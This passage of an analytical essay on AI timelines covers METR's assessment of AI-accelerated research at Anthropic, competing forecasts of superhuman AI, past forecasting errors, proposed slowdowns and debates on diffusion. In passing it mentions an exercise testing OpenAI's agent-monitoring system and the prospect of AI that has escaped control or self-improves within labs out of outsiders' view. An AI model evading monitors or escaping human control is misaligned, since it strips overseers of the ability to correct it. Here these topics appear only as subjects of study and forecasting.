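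Cotra then treats labour and experimental compute as equally important, so labour must grow with the square of software progress. She estimates an uplift of about a factor of four to nine, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Her final guess is about a factor of ten, with wide uncertainty.

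Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal emoji polls on Slack, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. If that figure is accurate and research compute stays fixed, Greenblatt's formula gives software progress 3.9 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all progress, overall progress would be about 2.5 times as fast.

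METR called these polls very loose evidence. If employees overestimated their speed by about half, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did, the real gain was eightfold and the total pace was 2.1, close to METR's estimate. That agreement is weak evidence, because nobody knows whether the same correction applies at Anthropic. METR (2026) had already criticised an employee survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

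Even these favourable self-reports do not show self-sustaining acceleration. In the spring, Anthropic's employees put their uplift at about four. A rise from four to 12 in six months, while the index rose by perhaps 14 points, amounts to growth of about 8% per point, below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15%. The two polls used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how researchers could report large gains and still fall short of that threshold.

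### What caused the acceleration

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This figure is a very uncertain guess, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the most important factor.

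METR's account is that other factors started the acceleration and AI now causes most of it. For that to be true, those factors must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew, or the scores would have curved upward. That could easily have happened, for example if one improved training method gave a temporary boost. But an account that depends on two changes roughly cancelling out is a reason to look closely at simpler explanations.

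nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, offers one. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were then too weak for anyone to credit them with the change. Anthropic's scores showed no such break in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic gained from the same training method a year later, and AI assistance had little to do with it.

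This explanation fits the data well. In each case the trend was roughly straight, became about twice as steep, and then was roughly straight again. If AI assistance had added another acceleration, one might also have expected the leading scores across all companies to double their pace a second time, but they have not.

This alternative explanation fits the timing and the interview evidence less well. Anthropic had been training reasoning models for some time before October 2025, so it would also have to explain the delay. METR knew how much compute the company used in each part of training, and still credited AI with most of the recent increase. METR's reasons are redacted, so readers can't tell whether it considered this alternative and rejected it.

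The two explanations predict different future scores. If a training method caused the change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about the new rate until the method stops producing gains. If AI caused it, each better model should make the next one arrive sooner or improve more, and OpenAI's scores should show a second break. Scores that rise in a straight line through 2027 would support nostalgebraist's explanation, while scores that curve upward would support METR's.

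Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made the researchers more productive but disputes how much of the acceleration this explains. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in research compute, which is used for experiments. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for those tests.

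The argument follows from Greenblatt's formula. If AI makes labour *K* times as productive and research compute has a constant unit price, the company does best to increase that compute *K*-fold too. Labour then accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% this way would attribute 44 percentage points to AI and 36 to research compute, with the remaining 20% of the total coming from elsewhere. If the pace doubles, these shares correspond to factors of about 1.36 for AI, 1.28 for research compute and 1.15 for the rest, which multiply to 2.

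Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, quotes one Anthropic researcher as saying they are now limited only by "ideas & compute" and no longer by code. One would expect this if AI had made programming easy and experiments had become the bottleneck.

Tadepalli considers several replies. The most serious is that research compute gets more expensive as a company adds more of it. The company has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers, so it would add less than the simple calculation assumes. But for AI's share of the combined effect to reach 80%, the price of each extra unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. Another reply is that Anthropic may have been slow to move its chips. For AI's share to be 80% in that case, Anthropic would need to have made less than a third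 of the best adjustment after a full year, and Tadepalli doubts that a leading company would neglect such an important decision for so long.

A critic could also give labour a larger exponent. If it were 0.9, with 0.1 for compute, nearly all the credit would still go to AI. Tadepalli considers this implausible because Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests that they don't consider compute a minor input.

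The argument's weakness is that it infers what Anthropic did from what would have been sensible. Chips were scarce in 2026 and their prices had risen, so the company may have wanted more research compute than it could get. Tadepalli has shown that research compute could explain much of the acceleration, but confirming this would require data on Anthropic's actual compute use.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic would not have bought the extra compute without productive AI, then removing the AI would also have removed the compute's contribution, and METR's larger share is a fair measure of what AI changed. Tadepalli's smaller share measures what AI would have achieved with the old compute budget, which is the relevant figure for an explosion driven by software alone. It also matters to regulators, since a limit on research compute would slow progress more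 if compute had caused much of the increase.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, written before Tadepalli's post, argued that if labour alone had doubled the pace, the strictest theories of a compute bottleneck would have to be wrong. Tadepalli's argument weakens that inference, because a rise in research compute would have kept the bottleneck from appearing. Davidson thinks compute could still become a limit later. He treats the assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow.

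He also observes that the acceleration would not be harmless even if AI did not cause it. Progress must then have become easier for some other reason, which would also help future AI researchers.

### One company without a comparison group

METR compared Anthropic's progress before and after October 2025, but it couldn't observe how Anthropic would have progressed without AI during the same year. Other companies are poor controls because they also use AI in their research and change their methods at different times. Anthropic's hiring, training methods and compute changed along with its use of AI, which makes their effects hard to separate. In an experiment that randomly assigned teams to work with or without AI, those other changes would affect both groups.

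The results may also not apply to other companies. Anthropic has focused on coding, and a company with weaker coding agents or a different balance of staff and chips could gain less. OpenAI published its own report on research acceleration in September 2026, but its results can be compared with Anthropic's only as far as both measure the same thing over the same period.

The kind of task also limits the conclusion, since a program or another language model can grade most of the tests behind the index. METR does not know how closely the scores track messier work and warned that the acceleration might not extend there. Many of Anthropic's tests are also close to saturation. A true doubling in the pace of progress on these tasks would matter for AI research, much of which has measurable goals, but it would not mean that AI was becoming useful twice as fast in every kind of work.

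Anthropic has reasons to report high figures and reasons to report low ones. Chan and Huamani note that it was preparing what could be the largest share offering ever, and rapid progress appeals to investors. But high figures also bring the company closer to its own safety threshold, attract regulators, and are awkward given its chief executive's call for a slowdown. The August report erred on the low side, so the company does not always exaggerate.

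METR criticised the redactions even though it depends on companies for access and acknowledged that such criticism could reduce that access in future. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking an unlikely explanation for the result. The finding changed the views of several forecasters, but those who relied only on the public assessment had not seen the missing evidence.

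### What outsiders would need to see

Evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates compute, and gives a first snapshot of each.

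Compute would be the most useful of these for the dispute over causes, if Anthropic reported it as a series and separated research from training. A quarterly record going back to March 2024 could show whether research compute grew faster after October 2025, which a single snapshot can't. Anthropic could set the first quarter at 100 and publish only the changes, so it would not have to reveal how many chips it owns. If research compute stayed on its earlier trend, Tadepalli's explanation would fail. If it grew much faster, METR's 80% would need to include a large indirect effect.

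Staff numbers in the same form would show how much of the increase hiring could explain. Outsiders would need every model's score on every test, and the date employees first got access to each model, to check the size of the acceleration. They could then repeat the analysis under different assumptions about difficulty and see whether the estimate of 1.1 or 2.9 fits better as new models arrive.

Estimates of progress in algorithms are harder to publish, since they may hint at which methods worked. Companies could release them after a year, when competitors would gain less from them, or let several independent groups examine the full evidence and report separately whether they agree. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from multiple organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Mowshowitz supports having Congress subpoena the unredacted assessment.

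Comparable data from OpenAI would best test nostalgebraist's explanation, because OpenAI adopted large-scale reasoning training earlier. If its unreleased models also began to improve faster in 2026, a delayed gain from that training could not explain both companies' results. Outside access to OpenAI is possible. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside the company testing the system that monitors its AI agents, though the exercise concerned security, not the pace of research.

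## What forecasters expect and how earlier forecasts turned out

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Six months earlier, the median expert on a large forecasting panel had expected general AI in 2050. The two forecasts predict different milestones, but most of the gap comes from different beliefs about AI self-improvement. Past forecasts give some support to the earlier date, because nearly everyone has recently underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, but nobody has a track record of predicting when general AI will arrive.

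### The main current forecasts

The 2050 date comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel's strict definition of AGI is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

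The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI arriving before 2100. The median year of 2050 assumes that it does arrive by then, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Reports that give only the year 2050 make the experts sound more confident than they are. Someone who held all the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI at only 40% by 2050 and at 50% by about 2057.

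The AI Futures Project forecasts two other milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. A company would rather have such an AI without any human researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so be able to automate all white-collar work.

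Other forecasts mostly fall in between. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026, prediction markets had central estimates in the 2030s. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI had fallen from fifty years to five, even for versions of the question that require skill with robots.

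Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate as 2026–2027. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted that AGI was five to ten years away, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) on the website AI Forecast Ledger.

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Their median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047.

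| Who | When asked | What they forecast | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Some AI company leaders | Early 2026 | AGI, by their own definitions | 2027–2030 |
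| Prediction markets | Early 2026 | AGI, by several definitions | 2030s |
| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | Affordable AGI for all desk jobs | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts on the panel | April–May 2026 | Affordable AGI for all desk jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |

Fewer forecasts bear on claim 3, the short step from general to superhuman AI. Lifland and colleagues include a simple model by Tom Davidson that reaches superintelligence in about a year. It assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. The panel forecast AI's impact by 2040, but not the length of the takeoff. Experts gave an 11% chance that the impact would be comparable to the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. These forecasters evidently consider a fast transition by 2040 possible but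 unlikely.

### Why the dates are decades apart

Definitions explain less of the gap than one might expect. A superhuman AI researcher has to master only one profession, and a company could keep it for internal use, whereas the panel's AGI must be on sale, affordable and excellent at every desk job. But Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard of ability than the panel's, and give it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. The harder definition adds perhaps a year to their forecast, but it could add decades for someone who thinks AI could automate its own research and still struggle with law or management. How much a definition matters therefore depends on what the forecaster believes about self-improvement, so the 23 years can't be divided neatly into separate causes.

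The surveys' dates also matter because the panel answered before the release of GPT-6 Astra and before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's revisions give an idea of how much this news could change a forecast. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely, a shift of about a year. Eli Lifland changed his forecast more. His August median for an easier milestone, the full automation of coding, was January 2030.

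Panel members have changed their minds more slowly. Over the nine months to May 2026, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact in 2040 rose by only 0.20 on the panel's ten-level scale. A new survey would probably give an earlier date than 2050, but only an unusually large revision would bring the panel close to 2027.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them. The AI Futures forecast comes from six authors who specialise in fast transitions. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff see unreleased models, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress and have money invested in it.

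Superforecasters and experts on the panel give dates only three years apart, so choosing respondents for their forecasting skill makes little difference. Most of the disagreement is within each group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement among experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even a panel of like-minded people would therefore give a wide range of dates.

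The largest difference concerns claim 4, that AI will greatly speed up its own improvement. In a 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. At that pace, the six years of progress between 2018 and 2024 would take two years. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI did better than human researchers on month-long projects, so even then they thought a threefold acceleration by 2029 unlikely.

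METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest that 8% is too low, although they concern only one company. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, think AI has already sped up progress 1.7-fold and will soon speed it up much more. Most of the gap between 2027 and 2050 probably comes from this belief and the belief that success in AI research will quickly carry over to all other desk work.

### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

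When Kokotajlo and his co-authors began work on *AI 2027* in the summer of 2024, his median for the intelligence explosion was 2027. By publication in April 2025, it had moved to 2028. They kept the story in 2027 partly because that was still his modal year, the most likely one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The modal year can be earlier than the median. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next several years 15%, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably come later.

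In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later again. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, several newspapers made the change look larger than it was by comparing the most likely year from the old scenario with the new medians.

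In 2026 the dates moved earlier instead. The table gives the two longest-serving forecasters' median dates for the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
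| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed much of the April change to METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated that these doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. However, the forecasters had chosen the inputs to each method themselves and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

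In November all the authors moved their forecasts to 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build than an automated coder. A forecaster can reasonably change direction, because if the dates always moved the same way, the next revision would be predictable. But within twenty months Kokotajlo's dates moved more than a year later and then about two years earlier, so no single update deserves much weight.

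The medians also don't show how unsure some of the forecasters were. In August, Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance of one by June 2027 and a 90% chance of one by October 2070.

### From an acceleration to a date

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest influence on the November forecast. Lifland and colleagues combine its two main estimates, that the pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, into an AI-driven acceleration factor of 1.7, which matches 2<sup>0.8</sup>. They then use several methods to estimate a date from that figure and related data.

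The simplest method estimates AI's "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth running, and assumes that it keeps improving at the recent rate. It then reaches the level of a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty about the inputs is treated. This method assumes no further acceleration, so a growing contribution from AI would make the date earlier.

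Another method extrapolates labour uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the authors track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals:

time remaining = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

In August, Kokotajlo put the current uplift for coding at 2, the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The calculation uses the uplift minus 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting point. If the current uplift were 12, the figure Anthropic's employees gave METR in October, only about four months would remain. If employees overestimate their uplift by half and the real figure is 8, about seven months would remain.

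The November version of this method gives mid-2028 for the harder milestone of a superhuman AI researcher. That is the latest date from any method, even though it relies on self-reports that the authors think may be too high. Extending Anthropic's data on the share of research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027. Another method estimates how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research productivity. It gives December 2027 if the employees' reports are accurate, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago.

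The most elaborate method uses the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures with different values for its uncertain inputs. The authors keep only the simulations with an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.7 in November 2026. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. If they also require an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date is later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the simulations that reached 1.7.

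This filtering has a serious weakness, which is that it corrects only the model's inputs. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. When something that unlikely happens, the inputs may have been too pessimistic, or the model may be wrong in some deeper way. The authors looked for the source of the error but reached no strong conclusions.

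The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. If Tadepalli is right that extra research compute explains much of the acceleration, AI's contribution would be about 1.36 instead of 1.7, and the dates that depend on it would be later.

In August the authors judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and AI's effect on research productivity was well behind their other measures. In November they put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. METR dates the faster progress from October 2025, so part of this reversal must reflect better information about the past year rather than progress made in those three months.

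### Surveys of researchers

The survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom that Urban relied on in 2015 had a median date for human-level AI of around 2040 to 2050. That median was at least fourteen years too late by the looser standards under which GPT-6 Astra already counts as AGI, but it could still be right by the panel's strict standard. The survey's 10% chance of reaching superintelligence within two years of human-level AI is just as hard to judge, because people disagree about whether the two years have begun.

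AI Impacts' later surveys are more informative because it asked mostly the same questions twice. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, but one chatbot can't have given researchers much evidence about the 2050s. A revision of 13 years in 14 months therefore suggests that the 2060 forecast had little basis.

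Some of the change may come from who answered, since the 2022 survey had only about 700 participants from two venues. The dates also depend on analysts' judgement. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, respondents give only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. According to Sarma and colleagues, different wordings of the same definition can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years, as much as the whole revision. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than either date.

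Researchers were much further off about when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a prize of a million dollars each. In December 2024, the median estimate of more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054. OpenAI's AI agents solved one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did better in 2025, when they gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040.

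### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares different groups' forecasts with the results of the past year and a half. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

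| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon | Panel medians: 3 to 3.5 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
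| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The time horizon is the most striking case because a forecast proved too low so quickly. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year. It was still only about half the six hours that Todd had estimated for Mythos from its other scores.

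Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. On the curve that test scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a very low score may soon double a much higher one.

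Todd chose which forecasts to score, and the result supports his own 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But the panel recorded its forecasts in advance, so the errors are real. They are not independent, however, and if the faster trend explains most of them, forecasters made one large mistake that affected many of their answers. Not every forecast was too cautious. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

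### Predictions that came too early

AI also has a long history of predictions that failed because they were too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training for the job. Instead, the number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, an increase of 17.3%, and there was still a shortage. Hinton's career advice would have been bad even if his forecast had come true on time, because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

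AI Forecast Ledger, which grades prominent predictions, also marks three for 2025 as failures. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of the year, Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce, and Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code. Amodei's prediction looks more like a case of bad timing than the other two do, at least at his own company, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the approved code by May 2026.

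Only one of the site's five settled predictions came true. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted, in a bet against the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold.

The site selects bold claims by famous people, so one success in five is not a useful estimate of how often such predictions come true. Settled predictions about AGI are also biased. A 2020 prediction that AGI would arrive by 2025 was proved wrong when 2025 ended, but a prediction of 2060 can't be proved wrong before then unless AGI comes early. As long as AGI has not arrived, every settled prediction of its date will have been too early, even if predictions of 2060 are further from the truth. Todd's comparison is better evidence because it uses test scores, where a forecast of 32% can turn out too high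 or too low.

### Do good test forecasts mean good AGI forecasts?

The case for trusting the AGI forecasts of people who forecast test scores well is that the same trends drive test scores and progress toward AGI. People who expected the faster progress of 2024 to continue were right about mathematics and programming, and the same expectation leads to an earlier date for AGI. People who underestimated the trend should at least explain why they won't do so again.

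However, in the panel's results, past errors did not predict which group would give the later date. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters had predicted slower recent AI progress than experts had. If that pattern carried over to AGI, their date would be later than the experts', but it is three years earlier. Their median date for AI succeeding 80% of the time at eight-hour software tasks is also earlier, at 2028 against the experts' 2030. Superforecasters may have learned from their mistakes, since their expectations of AI's impact rose about twice as much as the experts' did over nine months.

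Correcting the AGI forecasts for past errors doesn't work either, because the size of the correction depends on the question. Todd's FrontierMath forecast for 2030 nearly came true in about thirteen months instead of four or five years, roughly four times as fast. Dividing the panel's 24-year wait by four would move its AGI forecast to 2032. But the share of work done with AI's help was only about 1.4 times the forecast, and forecasts for the economy as a whole were about right. To count as AGI in the panel's forecast, a system must do nearly everything in every desk job, which depends on messy work at least as much as on mathematics, so the errors in mathematics forecasts are a poor basis for a correction.

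The Forecasting Research Institute could test the link properly, since many of the same people have answered both the settled questions and the questions about AGI dates. If the most accurate people on the settled questions also gave much earlier AGI dates than the rest, that would be a good reason to trust the earlier dates. The best questions would be about whole jobs, such as how often AI can replace a freelancer for a month without supervision. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of settled forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, and these questions would be settled years before the ones about AGI.

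For now, the record of earlier forecasts is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI progress is about to slow down. It also makes a date well before 2050 more plausible than the panel's median suggests. It supports 2027 much more weakly, because that date depends on an acceleration that none of those forecasts tested.

### Slowing down on purpose

Every date in this section also depends on what companies and governments decide to do. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's authors had not been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for government intervention, and some had assumed there would be none. They now forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. The panel's question has no such condition, so panel members may have allowed for regulation, war or a voluntary pause. This difference could explain some of the gap between 2027 and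 2050.

A slowdown has become more likely since most of these people answered. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI should improve more slowly, partly because it had been advancing "drastically fast" since the summer. In a survey reported in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

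*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

The postponement probably has the smaller effect, though it sounds like the bigger sacrifice. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can use the six weeks to improve the methods for the postponed run. If the company waited 14 days before using each new model for research, and did so throughout the takeoff, this would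 delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

The wait has more effect than the postponed training run, which happens only once, because it repeatedly lengthens what Ord calls the generation time, the time from one AI system to the successor it helps to build. These estimates come from a model whose forecasts missed the acceleration of 2026, and they rest on the generous assumption that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They are still useful for comparing measures. None of the measures would move a forecast from 2027 to 2050. That would take years of restraint by every leading developer, including those in China, which is why Lifland wants an international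 agreement.

Such conditions make a forecast harder to judge afterwards. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, the authors could say that a slowdown was the reason, and they might be right if their warnings had helped to cause it. They could prevent this dispute by stating in advance how much delay counts as "substantial". By their own estimate, Anthropic's six-week postponement could justify the forecast being off by two or three days.

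## Whether rapid AI progress brings equally rapid change in society

Claim 5 is that the resulting AI will change everything quickly, with very good or very bad effects. Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 don't settle this, because a company could have such a system while most hospitals, firms and governments carried on much as before. Although AI's abilities have grown fast, economists have so far found only small effects on output and employment. But AI has spread within months in some uses that need nobody's permission, and several of the worst predicted harms would come from such uses.

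### The argument that diffusion sets the pace

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Their argument has four main premises.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates invention, innovation and adoption. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, and adoption is the decision to use a product. Different factors limit how fast each can happen, and a new method changes the economy only after products based on it have spread through many industries (diffusion). This is hard to dispute for most economic effects, since even a model that reads X-rays perfectly saves a hospital nothing until the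 hospital uses it.

Their second premise is that adoption will be slow, as it was for earlier general-purpose technologies, and slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. This relies on precedent, and AI differs from some of those earlier technologies. Factories had to install wiring and motors to use electricity, while anyone with a phone can use a chatbot the day it is released. But companies still need time to reorganise around a new tool, and most of the economic gain may depend on this reorganisation.

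The third premise is that people and organisations will stay in control of AI, so that they can delay or refuse its adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, and expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work. Writers who fear superintelligence object to this premise most, because an AI that had escaped control could change society without anyone adopting it.

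Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff, so they do not try to describe what comes after the advanced but controllable AI they foresee. They offer their view as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so a reader could agree with them about the median and still think there is a one-in-five chance of something much faster. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply from a writer who expects far larger changes, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but this doesn't show which of its premises is wrong.

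In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold that human and organisational change, more than AI's abilities, will determine how fast society changes. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by leading AI agents.

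The larger change is in how Kapoor and colleagues treat obstacles. If someone says that AI will soon cure most diseases, a skeptic may reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but think this should start the discussion instead of ending it, since regulators might be able to speed up trials or let computer simulations replace part of the testing. This makes their position more useful but less predictive, because if governments can remove an obstacle, how long it has lasted is a weaker guide to how long it will remain.

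They contrast their view with "technological determinism", in which superintelligence simply overcomes such obstacles, and cite Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example. That is unfair to Amodei, who mostly disagrees with them about how much delay the obstacles will cause.

### Whether superhuman AI would have to wait

An intelligence explosion would need very little diffusion. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies use their new systems internally first, so much of AI research could be automated without outsiders noticing. A company might then go from human-level AI to superintelligence while a typical firm was still learning to use a chatbot. The first premise of *AI as Normal Technology* would then be true, but society would have been adapting to a system several generations old.

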